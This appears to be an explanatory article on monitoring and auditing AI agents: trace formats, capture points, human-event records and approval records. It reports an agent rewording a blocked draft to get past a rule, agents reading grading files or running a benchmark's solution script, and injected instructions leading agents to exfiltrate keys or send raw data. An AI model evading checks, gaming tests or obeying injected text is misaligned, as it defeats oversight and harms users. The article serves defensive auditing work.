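# Monitoring and auditing AI agents that work with people: logs, behavioural probes and decision records

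## What agent records are for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, over several steps, to pursue a goal set by a person or another system. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as reading a file, searching a database, sending a message or paying an invoice. Because an agent changes things outside the conversation, the people it works for or affects may later need to find out what it did and who allowed it. Monitoring and auditing help them do this, and auditing especially depends on records that someone arranged to keep before anything went wrong.

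The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests to run a function, for example to query a database or send an email. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the instructions, carries out the tool calls and returns the results until the task ends. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. Records also depend on the harness, which usually writes them, so they leave out whatever its programmers did not think to record.

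An event is one recorded occurrence, with at least an actor, an action and a time ("the agent queried the customer table at 14:02"). A trace links the events of one run and connects each one to the step that started it. A record is broader and includes everything about a run that remains available to someone who was not there, including people's approvals and messages.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for these records. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent's message is also an event, but it proves only that the agent wrote it.

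### The disclosed email

In a hypothetical case slightly adapted from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a firm's agent reads customer records and drafts an email. An automatic rule blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it, an employee approves the new version, and the harness sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information.

Suppose the firm's log holds only two entries, a database query and a sent email. Both are accurate, and together they make the run look routine. But the log omits the blocked draft, the rewrite and the approval, and without them, as Nian and colleagues observe, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the rule. The agent may have removed the detail that the rule caught but left in another that the rule was never written to catch, in which case the rule needs fixing. Or it may have reworded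 the same detail until the rule no longer recognised it. To tell which happened, an auditor needs both drafts and a record of what triggered the block.

Even the database entry may be of little use if it shows that the agent made a query but omits the query's terms and the data returned. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the private information came from the customer records or the employee's instructions, or whether the model made it up.

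Whether the run broke a rule is a separate question from whether it did harm. The version that went out may have followed every rule the firm had written and still disclosed something it should not have. Or the firm may require a privacy officer to look at any blocked draft, in which case the run broke that rule when the draft was rewritten, before anything was sent. To determine whether a rule was broken, an auditor needs to know which rules were in force that day and what each check returned.

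Responsibility is even harder to establish. The employee approved the email, but the approval screen may have shown only a summary, or not shown that the rule had stopped an earlier version. Someone else decided which customer records the agent could read, and someone wrote the rule. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in real deployments as a chain from user to agent to tool to outside service, possibly with a human approval in between. A log that lists the agent as sender records only one link in that chain.

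It may also be unclear whether to believe the evidence, because the firm holds nearly all of it and much of it comes from the harness whose conduct is in dispute. The recipient can reasonably wonder whether someone edited the log after the complaint arrived. The recipient's own copy of the email is the only evidence the firm can't alter.

Nian and colleagues turn these questions into five measurable dimensions of auditability and claim that nobody could answer the questions with confidence for most deployed agent systems. They may well be right, but their evidence is indirect. They rely largely on a scan of six open-source projects, which produced 617 security findings, and reason that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They examined no commercial deployment and acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

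### Observability, monitoring, auditability, auditing and accountability

These five words overlap in ordinary use, and a firm can easily have one of the things without the others.

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory page of a widely used project for instrumenting software, defines observability as understanding a system from outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. The person asking is typically an engineer trying to fix a fault. In the email case, the engineer's dashboard might show that the run took nine seconds, used two tools and had one error. That is enough to find a slow database, but it would not be enough to address the recipient's complaint. Nian and colleagues note that a dashboard can display prompts and tool names but omit the approvals, the kinds of data involved and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against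 later changes.

Monitoring means watching for trouble, usually while there is still time to intervene, and it need not leave a record. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare it to a messaging service that can delete harmful messages immediately without keeping the chat history. At the time, some cloud providers already offered business customers roughly this arrangement for language models, with live checks for abuse but no lasting log of inputs or outputs. The rule that blocked the first draft was a monitor in this sense. If it had then deleted the draft, the monitor would still have worked, but the firm could not have reconstructed what it had blocked.

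Chan and colleagues point out that real-time monitoring also has a limit, because a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) can catch only the problems it can recognise as they happen. The deployer would miss an email that looks harmless to everyone except its recipient.

Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability, auditing and accountability as a property, a process and a goal. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing means examining that evidence to reconstruct what happened, compare it with the rules and assign responsibility. A firm achieves accountability when an auditor can say whether the system complied and who answers for any breach. The firm in the example determined most of its auditability when it configured the harness, perhaps months before the complaint, so an auditor who arrives the day after the complaint can do little to improve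 it.

Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. Without a log, the firm could still be accountable in the everyday sense by apologising, paying compensation and accepting the blame. But it could not find out whether to rewrite the rule, change the agent or redesign the approval screen, and if it blamed the employee, the employee could not offer much of a defence. Fixing the problem and treating the employee fairly seem better reasons to keep records than the definition.

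Preventive measures, such as confining the agent, limiting its tools and blocking dangerous actions, don't remove the need for monitoring, though some people would rather spend the money on them. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that confinement works against failures that somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. Nian and colleagues add that blocked actions still need an explanation and allowed ones still need a trace. The email case supports these arguments, though it is invented and so is weak evidence. The firm's preventive rule fired, but the disclosure happened anyway.

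### Where the practice comes from

In 1983 the US Department of Defense's computer security centre published criteria for judging whether a system was fit to hold classified information. All but the lowest classes of trusted system had to support an audit of what users did. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) explains how to comply. At the lowest level that required auditing, each entry had to record the date and time, the type of event, whether it succeeded, a unique identifier for the person behind it, and the name of any file or other object involved. The criteria asked for enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that acted, or "on whose behalf the actions were taken". Records of AI agents have to meet the same need, because when a program acts, the record has to lead back to a person.

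According to the guide, administrators could use such a trail to review who had opened what, spot repeated attempts to get past the protections, and assess the damage when an attempt succeeded. The guide adds that the trail could deter misuse, but only if users knew that the audit existed. The modern definition of *audit trail* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires more: a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from beginning to result. The 1987 fields would record too little of the email case. They would show that a process working for a certain employee successfully opened a customer file, but they have no place for a rejected draft or for anyone's reasons for approving the next one.

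Engineers of large web services needed records for a different purpose. A single request might pass through many machines, and they had to find the one that had failed. An ordinary log line is a message with a timestamp, and according to OpenTelemetry it usually lacks context, such as where in the program the call came from. Distributed tracing adds this context by recording each operation as a span, with a name, a start time, a duration and descriptive attributes. The first span covers the whole request, and the others are nested beneath it as children. Loading a web page might produce one span for the gateway that receives the request, another for the service behind it and a third for the database. Agent traces use the same structure, with model calls and tool calls as the children. Its weakness for audit is that it records the order and nesting of steps but not what each step relied on,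 so, as Nian and colleagues point out, an investigator has to infer the dependencies. In the email case, the trace would show that the customer query came before the draft, but not that the private detail passed from one to the other.

Chan and colleagues brought these concerns together for AI agents in January 2024. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examined three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers would show a bank or website that it was dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would flag bad behaviour as it happened. Activity logs would preserve inputs and outputs for investigators. They concentrated on agents already in service because testing before release misses later changes. Users and deployers connect new tools and write new prompts, so two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently.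 Agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and Chan and colleagues called for more study of these measures before anyone imposed them. They also warned that once agents do much of what people do, information about an agent is practically information about its user.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design an agent to automatically record its activities in detail, which no human assistant does. This ought to make agents easier to audit than people, but the paper finds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for older methods of supervision.

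Agents are increasingly used to change things, not just look them up. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and sorted them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Action tools, which edit files, send emails or operate a browser, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

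The 65% figure is based on downloads, so it is not the proportion of agents' steps that change something. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (the packages in which developers distribute tools). Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it, so a package with many action tools counts heavily even if its owner runs only one of them. The data also leave out remotely hosted servers, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The rise in the action share is harder to dismiss, because among tools from registered companies it went from 21% to 71%.

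Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that record-keeping has not kept pace, and that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale at which firms now deploy them. They give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They say that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical, and that the data would still be scattered among companies that do not share it. Their article is an opinion piece and is not based on a survey, but the trade-off it describes is real, and the incidents of 2026 gave investigators a chance to see what their records lacked.

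### From capture to report

A working system would record the email roughly as follows. The harness, and ideally a second program outside its control, logs each event as it happens: the query, the first draft, the block, the rewrite and the sending. The approval system adds what the employee saw and did. Identifiers link every event to a particular agent and to the person whose authority it was using. Software combines the linked events into decision records, which connect each action to its inputs, the stated reasons, the rule check, the approval and the result, and stores them so that later changes can be detected. Monitors check events during the run, and between real tasks the firm may test the agent's behaviour with planted cases whose right answers it already knows. When the complaint arrives, an auditor retrieves the decision records for that email, checks them against the recipient's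 copy and the mail server's log, and writes an attribution report: which step let the private information through, who or what was responsible for that step, and how strong the evidence is. Information can be lost at any of these stages, and the auditor can rarely recover it.

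## Where an agent's actions are captured

A firm can record an agent's run in four places: inside the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system beneath the agent, and at the company that serves the model. None of the four gives a complete record. A firm that records only at the gateway gets roughly the log from the email case, which shows a query and a sent email with nothing in between.

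### Inside the harness

Instructions, model replies, tool calls and tool results all pass through the harness, so most records start there. The usual record is a trajectory, which Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentSpy* as a sequence of steps, each with the model's reasoning, its action and the result. Some of what the harness handles never leaves it, so a gateway can't record it. In the email case, for example, if the rule runs inside the harness, the blocked draft never reaches a tool.

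A trajectory records an agent's actions but not what happens inside each one. When an agent runs a helper script, the harness logs the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. Bühler and colleagues add that some providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the harness can log the actions but not readable reasoning. Some harnesses also omit tool calls that they carried out themselves. Recording at the harness adds little to the running time, but programmers have to write the logging code for each framework and fix it when the framework changes.

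### How spans make a trace

Each span has its own identifier, those of its trace and parent, and start and end times. Software uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree, even if the spans come from several machines and arrive out of order. This works across machines only if the caller passes the trace identifier with its request. Otherwise the receiving service starts a new trace, and an investigator has to match the two traces by time and content.

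OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how to name the spans of generative AI agents. The email run would have an `invoke_agent` span at the top, and beneath it `chat` spans for the model calls and `execute_tool` spans for running the query and sending the email. The conventions require only two fields on every agent span, the type of operation and the model's provider. The agent's name, version and identifier are required only where they exist or apply. Even the provider field can be wrong, because many companies offer models through OpenAI's interface and the logging code may not be able to tell which company's model is being used.

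The conventions leave out instructions and messages unless someone chooses to record them, and warn that messages are likely to contain personal information. OpenTelemetry's blog post *Inside the LLM Call* says the default data also omit tool arguments, leaving such things as model names, durations and counts of tokens (words or parts of words). With these defaults, an auditor of the email run would find several model calls and might suspect a rewrite, but could not read either draft. The agent document also predefines no operation for a rule check or a person's approval, so the firm would have to define its own.

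OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. The format has already changed. For example, the database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older logging code to keep producing the old format unless a user opts into the new one. Two agents in the same firm may therefore record the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name will miss the other agent's entries.

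### At a gateway between agent and tools

A tool gateway is a server that the harness calls instead of calling tools directly. It forwards each request, returns the result, and can record the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the time and the credentials. One gateway can serve many agents with different harnesses, and it can record their calls even if an agent's developer forgot to add logging. Version 1.39 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added names for calls made through the Model Context Protocol, which should make gateway records easier to join to the harness's own records.

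The gateway does not record model text that leads to no tool call, commands that an agent runs on its own machine, or what a tool's server does after it accepts a request. An agent with a command line can also bypass the gateway and contact outside computers directly unless the firm blocks every other route. The gateway adds a small delay to every call, and if it fails, all the tools stop working at once.

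Some evaluation systems put a similar intermediary between the harness and the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* that it may change the model's settings or the route its calls take, which would make the recorded run differ from an ordinary one. They raise this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason to record the settings the model actually received.

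### In the operating system: AgentSpy

A program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. AgentSpy runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and logs the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts. It also logs network traffic, which it uses to turn numerical addresses into host names. Bühler and colleagues leave out very frequent calls that name no file, program or host. Most of these calls act on files that are already open, so the log shows that a program opened a customer file but not which lines it read.

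In one task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. At one point the trajectory contained a single action, running a few lines of code, but the system log contained 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for seven titles. In another example, a malicious script uploads the user's private keys and then does the work the user expected. The trajectory records one successful command, while the system calls show the program `curl` opening a key file and connecting to an unapproved host.

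The main experiment used 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with "skills", folders of guidance and scripts written by developers. The researchers ran each task three times with each of three models, all in OpenAI's codex harness, and reduced every run to counts of the commands, files and hosts it used. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of three runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included runs of another task. This was an easy test because they chose the other task for having the most different skills, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a small departure within one task.

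Two of the researchers then inspected the AgentSpy report for each of the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations with three passing runs | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
| Activity unrelated to the task | 2 (5%) | 11 (41%) | 3 (14%) | 16 (18%) |
| Reading of the grading files (included in the row above) | 0 | 6 (22%) | 0 | 6 (7%) |
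| Result reached without the developers' guidance | 3 (8%) | 5 (19%) | 7 (33%) | 15 (17%) |

The outcome tests had missed all of this. In two combinations, DeepSeek's model had run the benchmark's own solution script. But the overall percentages are a poor guide to agents in general, because they depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. They also flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs that showed it could be much lower.

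The two inspectors disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, though some of their shared judgements look harsh. They counted a web search in the bibliography task as unrelated activity because the task hadn't asked for one, yet searching the web is a sensible way to check a citation. Ignoring guidance isn't necessarily misconduct either. In the same run, the agent was told to look up the references' identifiers but didn't. It still passed, correctly judging three references fake because their identifiers looked odd and it found no clear match for their titles. When the purpose of an action was unclear, the inspectors went back to the trajectory, since system calls don't show why an agent acted.

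In a second experiment, Bühler and colleagues tested whether fixed rules over system calls could catch attacks hidden in skills. They chose one case from each of five categories and ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. They used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model that earlier research had found easy to attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of these and in none of the other 32 runs. All four misses came from the same backdoor, which added an attacker's server to the project's settings as a place to send code. Adding the server only changed files in a folder the agent was allowed to write to and didn't use the network, so it broke no rule.

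The researchers compared ten monitored with ten unmonitored runs in each of twelve settings and found no significant effect on running time, but ordinary runs varied so much that the comparison could have detected only a large slowdown. Getting the necessary control of the machine may be harder for a firm, which lacks that control when a vendor hosts the agent. AgentSpy also has a virtual machine to itself for each run. On a server where one process handles many customers at once, system calls alone may not show which run opened a connection.

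### At the model provider

The provider receives everything the harness sends to the model and produces every response. Harnesses typically resend the conversation with each call, including the results of earlier tool calls, so the provider could rebuild much of the trajectory from these calls alone. If the provider encrypts the model's reasoning, it may be the only party able to read that reasoning.

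The model provider's logs can't show whether the harness carried out a tool call or returned the true result. If an agent uses models from two companies, each company has a record of only part of the run. Relying on these logs saves the deployer the work of recording, but an investigator then depends on what the provider kept and is willing to hand over.

The operator serving a model can also keep much less than the full text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a component that records the address and method of each request, the response time, and a hash of the request and of the response. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An auditor can use it to check whether a copy from elsewhere matches the original, but nobody can recover the text from it. If no other copy of the first draft survives, an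 auditor cannot use its hash to find out what the agent removed.

### Bringing the events into one schema

A request to a tool may be called a "function call" in one framework and "tool use" in another. The auditing engine A2E, which Wang and colleagues built to compare harnesses on benchmarks, handles such differences with adapters for nine harnesses. An adapter detects an activity in the framework's own format. The engine then labels it as an agent, chain, model call, tool or skill, and writes a span with its times, status and parent. When the run ends, the engine produces a summary with the status, number of turns, ordered tool calls, final answer and elapsed time. The summary includes the framework's raw output, so an investigator can check the original if the translation was wrong.

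Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of a common format with two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same programming task. Both scored zero, so the scores alone would have hidden how differently the runs went. In Google's ADK harness, the model made six calls, all to inspect the code, and changed nothing. In the LangGraph harness, it took 22 steps, built the software and got an example working, then ran out of time before the final tests. The adapters still depend on what each framework exposes, so A2E misses much the same things as the harness.

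A trace of one run may also not show why the agent behaved differently from the week before, since someone may have replaced the model or edited its instructions. Ojewale and colleagues therefore record model changes and deployments in the same log as requests. Small pieces of code called emitters report events such as `DeploymentCompleted` and `ServingConfigChanged`, and managers enter approvals and waivers through a separate command. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and free-form details. Each event also includes hashes that link it to the previous entry.

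Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a customer complains that a bank's assistant, in service for months, recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators filter the log by deployment and date, and find which model version and instructions were live and who had approved them. The researchers have built a small working library but haven't tried it in a real investigation, and they acknowledge that a sequence of events doesn't establish cause. Their core schema also has no field for a run or a parent step. To connect a deployment to the email trace, a firm would have to add the trace identifier to the free-form details, where two teams could easily give it different names.

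### The email run as six events

Suppose the firm has turned on content capture, the rule runs in the harness, tool calls go through a gateway, and the employee approves drafts in a separate system. Each event has an identifier, a time, an actor, an action, a parent and the shared trace identifier. The table lists each event's additional fields and shows what each capture point would hold.

| Event | Particular fields | Harness | Gateway | Operating system | Model provider |
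|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05, agent queries customer table | search terms, records returned | yes | yes | connection only | request and returned records |
| 14:02:07, agent writes first draft | text, model version | yes | no | no | yes |
| 14:02:08, rule blocks first draft | rule version, matching passage | yes | no | no | only if the harness informs the model |
| 14:02:10, agent writes second draft | text, model version | yes | no | no | yes |
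| 14:02:13, employee approves second draft | employee, text shown on screen | result only | no | no | no |
| 14:02:14, harness sends email | recipient, text, mail server's reference | yes | yes | connection only | request only |

The harness has the fullest account here only because it runs the rule itself and the agent starts no other programs. If the agent had used a script to fetch the customer records, perhaps only the system log would show that the script also opened a second file. The approval system needs to record the approval, because the harness receives the result but not what the employee saw.

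Joining these records also requires accurate clocks. If the approval system's clock were four seconds slow, the approval would appear at 14:02:09, before the second draft existed, and the employee would seem to have approved the blocked version. Including the draft's identifier in both entries would prevent that mistake.

### Storage and sampling

AgentSpy's main experiment used about 2 billion tokens over roughly 700 runs, or nearly 3 million per run. At about four bytes per token, a copy of everything sent to and from the model takes about 12 megabytes per run. A firm with 1,000 such runs a day would store 12 gigabytes, or 4.4 terabytes a year, before compression and without system logs. These runs were coding and other technical tasks, and an email run would need far less storage.

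Most of that text is repetition. The runs averaged less than six minutes, too short for a model to write 3 million tokens, so nearly all the tokens must have been input, much of it the same conversation sent again. If a conversation grows evenly over 30 model calls, the harness sends about 15 times its final length. Storing each message once would cut the 12 gigabytes to less than one. The firm would also need to keep any shortened version of the conversation that the harness gave the model.

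At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the full 4.4 terabytes would cost a firm of this size less than $100 a month. The cost of disk space alone therefore doesn't support Srikumar and Nguyen's argument that logging every call would be too expensive to be practical. Searching and securing the data would cost more, as would paying people to read it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. This helps protect privacy and keeps the main log smaller.

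Many firms reduce the volume by keeping only a sample of traces. If a firm keeps one run in ten at random, it can estimate average running times quite well, but there is a 90% chance that it has discarded the run behind any particular complaint. If the harness and gateway each choose a tenth independently, both halves are kept for only one run in a hundred. They can avoid this by basing the choice on the shared trace identifier.

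Choosing which traces to keep is difficult at the start of a run because little is known about the run yet. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port available for the decision. These would be the same for the disclosed email and for thousands of harmless ones. A firm can instead hold each trace until the run ends and keep those with errors or blocked actions. That would save the trace of the email run if the harness recorded the block, but not the trace of a disclosure that no rule had caught. Most of the runs in which AgentSpy's inspectors found unrelated activity might also be discarded, since all of those runs had passed their tests.

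## Recording what the people do

The email run contained only one human event, the approval. In longer work, a person may also change the instructions halfway, correct a draft by hand, take over for a few steps or throw the result away. A log of prompts leaves out most of this. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes two users who each ask an assistant for help a dozen times. Their transcripts are nearly identical, so the prompts alone don't distinguish them. One user is debugging, and every request follows an error. After each answer, this user changes the code and runs it successfully. The other pastes in one answer after another without attempting anything in between.

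### The events to record

At least eight kinds of human event matter to an auditor.

| Event | What to store | Where to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | full text, attachments, time of arrival | harness |
| Edit | text before and after, version edited, author | editor or shared workspace |
| Acceptance | which output, and where the person used it | the program where they used it |
| Rejection | which output, and any reason given | a button, or a later deletion |
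| Interruption | the new message or stop, and the step the agent had reached | harness |
| Takeover | start, end, and each action the person took | browser or shared workspace |
| Approval | screen shown, exact action, decision, times | approval system |
| No response | evidence that the output appeared, and how long the system waited | user interface |

Instructions, interruptions and approvals are the easiest to capture because the person addresses the system directly. Acceptance and rejection often happen in another program, and software may have to infer them. Someone who deletes a paragraph may have rejected it or just needed the space. The record should therefore store the deletion separately from any label that interprets it, such as "rejected".

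After a user interrupts an agent, an auditor should judge its later steps against the updated instructions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) distinguish additions, revisions and retractions. They inserted simulated interruptions into 165 web tasks, usually 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed only about 55% of the tasks after an addition, though newer models may do better. The harness should record when each message arrived and which model call first included it. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the agent ignored a correction or received it too late.

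### When the user asks for nothing

Taufer and colleagues propose a format called the Human-AI Interaction Description Language. It stores each exchange as one object with seven parts: the record's own metadata, the user's request, the prompt sent to the model, the response, the user's feedback, the problem they were working on, and details of the model. The request includes the user's code, output and errors at that moment. The format treats an exchange as a move from one state of the work to the next:

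$$S_i \xrightarrow{(R_i,\,A_i,\,F_i)} S_{i+1}$$

Here $S_i$ is the state of the work before the request $R_i$, $A_i$ is the response, $F_i$ is the user's assessment of it, and $S_{i+1}$ is the state afterwards. Separate rules interpret the stored facts. For example, if the state before a request contained an error, a rule labels the exchange "error recovery". An auditor who doubts the label can check the recorded error.

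The researchers built the format into JupyterLab, a program in which people write and run code in small cells, and tried it with 35 students on four assignments. They collected about 800 exchanges. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the student had access to the assistant but never used it. The submitted notebooks showed that in 23 of these cases the student had done comparatively well and was apparently managing alone, while in the other 14 the student was doing badly. In the assistant's log alone, all 37 cases look as if the student didn't need help. The number of requests students made was also a poor guide to how they were doing, since its correlation with the number of cells that ran successfully was only 0.12.

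These labels are rough. Code that runs without an error may still give the wrong answer, and a student who got help from a different chatbot would count as self-sufficient. The same ambiguity arises at work, since an employee who never corrects an agent may be satisfied with its output or may not be reading it. The software also captures the state of the work only when the student makes a request, so it misses most of what happens in between. But it uses few resources, adding less than 25 milliseconds to each exchange and storing a median of 4.5 kilobytes per record.

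### Who took each step

When a person and an agent take turns, the log needs to show who took each step. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to each complete 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and resume. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs. For each step, it records the action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the web page.

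Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, get past pages the agent couldn't handle, and supply preferences they hadn't stated earlier. Someone buying toothpaste, for instance, might not mention a brand until the agent started choosing the wrong one. The researchers learned these reasons from participants' comments afterwards. The actor label alone would show only that the participant had taken over from the agent.

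Guo and colleagues also measured how often control went back. Their handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more step. Using this and three other measures, they sorted participants into four styles:

- **Hands-off** users rarely intervened.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users made short, selective interventions and returned control.
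- **Takeover** users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves.

Twenty people are too few to establish four types of user, especially since the researchers set the number of groups in advance. The handback rate is still useful to an auditor, because when the person finished a task, the task's success is weak evidence that the agent could have finished it.

The dataset also shows that counts can mislead. The paper's introduction gives 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would make 35% of the steps human. But its averages per run imply only about 500 human steps, or 16%. Perhaps the two counts are based on different definitions of a human step. An auditor measuring how closely people supervised the agent would get very different answers from them.

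### What became of the agent's output

A chat log usually ends when the agent delivers its work. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) followed the work past that point by paying 50 professionals in 40 occupations to record their screens while they used Claude on problems from their own jobs. The researchers and participants turned 115 hours of recordings into graphs in which every human or agent action has a start and an end. Annotators then linked each request to the agent's output and to what the person did with it.

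In one recorded session, an architect asked Claude for a room layout, then spent about 14 minutes rebuilding the walls in Revit, a building-design program. The architect kept the layout's zoning but corrected its circulation. The chat log would not include this reworking.

Of the 692 responses that the annotators labelled, people used the output as it was in 65.9%, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. In legal work, they modified it in 41%. The annotators made a link only if the person acted on the output, so these percentages leave out any output that people ignored. A person who used an output unchanged may not have checked it.

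Models were unreliable at the labelling, even when the person's response was visible in the video. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.68 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 on a smaller set of cases. Models were worse at recognising rejections when they had the chat instead of the video. For now, a firm that wanted this kind of record would need people to watch the recordings, and constant screen recording would also intrude on employees' privacy.

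### When both work at once

In Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, an agent and a designer shared a canvas in Figma, a design program. The first version of the agent compared the canvas before and after each cycle of work but did not separate its own changes from the designer's, so it sometimes reverted or misread the designer's edits. Ten professional designers tried it, and those whose edits were reverted or misread avoided intervening again while it was working.

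The researchers then built a version that kept the two sets of changes apart and revised its plan when the designer's edits called for it. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns, each turn being the agent's complete response to one request. They worked alongside the agent in 33.73% of turns and stopped it in 7.06%. They watched it in 70.2% of turns, and watching would leave no trace in an ordinary log. In later interviews, the researchers showed the designers clips of their own sessions to learn why they had acted as they did. A designer might stop the agent because it had misunderstood the task, because its work was poor, or because another task had come up, and a log that recorded only a "stop" event would not distinguish between these reasons.

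A record that names one author per object would also misrepresent some of how the designers worked. The designers copied the agent's unfinished work and developed the copy elsewhere, or completed a subtask that was still on the agent's list.

### Merging the events into one timeline

To merge human and agent events, software needs each event's actor, start and end times, the object it affected, and its place in the original system's sequence. The software converts all the times to one clock, sorts the events, and checks that the resulting order is possible, for example that no draft was approved before it existed. It needs both start and end times because a human action can last many minutes and overlap with dozens of agent actions.

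A screen recording has a single clock, so Hayati and colleagues could place both sides on one timeline easily. A firm that combines records from separate systems has to estimate how far their clocks differ, which it can do when two systems exchange messages. Take the email run and suppose again that the approval system's clock is four seconds slow. In seconds after 14:02, the harness sends its request at $t_1 = 10.2$ by its own clock. The approval system logs the arrival at $t_2 = 6.3$ and its reply at $t_3 = 9.0$, and the harness receives the reply at $t_4 = 13.1$. The difference between the clocks is

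$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2} = \frac{-3.9 - 4.1}{2} = -4.0 \text{ seconds.}$$

Adding four seconds puts the approval at 14:02:13, after the second draft. The two messages took a total of 0.2 seconds to arrive, so the estimate is off by at most 0.1 seconds. The firm should keep the original times too, in case someone disputes the correction.

Even perfect clocks would not be enough to explain what happened when two edits conflict. This could happen if the employee can edit the second draft directly while the agent is still polishing it.

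| Time | Actor | Change | Version edited | Version saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | employee | deletes the customer's account number | 2 | 3 |
| 14:02:12 | agent | rewrites the greeting and saves the whole draft | 2 | 4 |

The account number is back in version 4 because the agent was still editing version 2, which contained the number, as the fourth column shows. The fault lies with the workspace, which let an edit of an old version overwrite a newer one. From the times alone, the agent would appear to have restored something the employee had just removed.

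### What to store with an approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. If the user approves, a log entry with their name and the word "approved" would be accurate but would not show whether they knew what was in the file.

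To show that they did know, the firm needs to store exactly what appeared on the screen, which details they had to click to see, and whether they clicked. It also needs to store the full action and the steps that led to it, because an auditor can only find out what the screen omitted by comparing the two. This can require storing more than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so the record should include the script as it was when approved.

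The firm should also record when the prompt appeared, when its window was in front and when the person answered. Someone who approves a page of text after one second can't have read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that they did read it, since they may have been away from the screen.

The record should also include the alternatives the person was offered, because someone who could only approve or abandon the task had less of a choice than someone who could edit the action or ask for an explanation. It should include the scope of the decision as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a single approval from permission for a session or longer. Every later action under a broad permission should link to the record of the person granting it. A hash of the approved action would let an auditor check that the harness carried out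 that action unaltered.

### How people approve in practice

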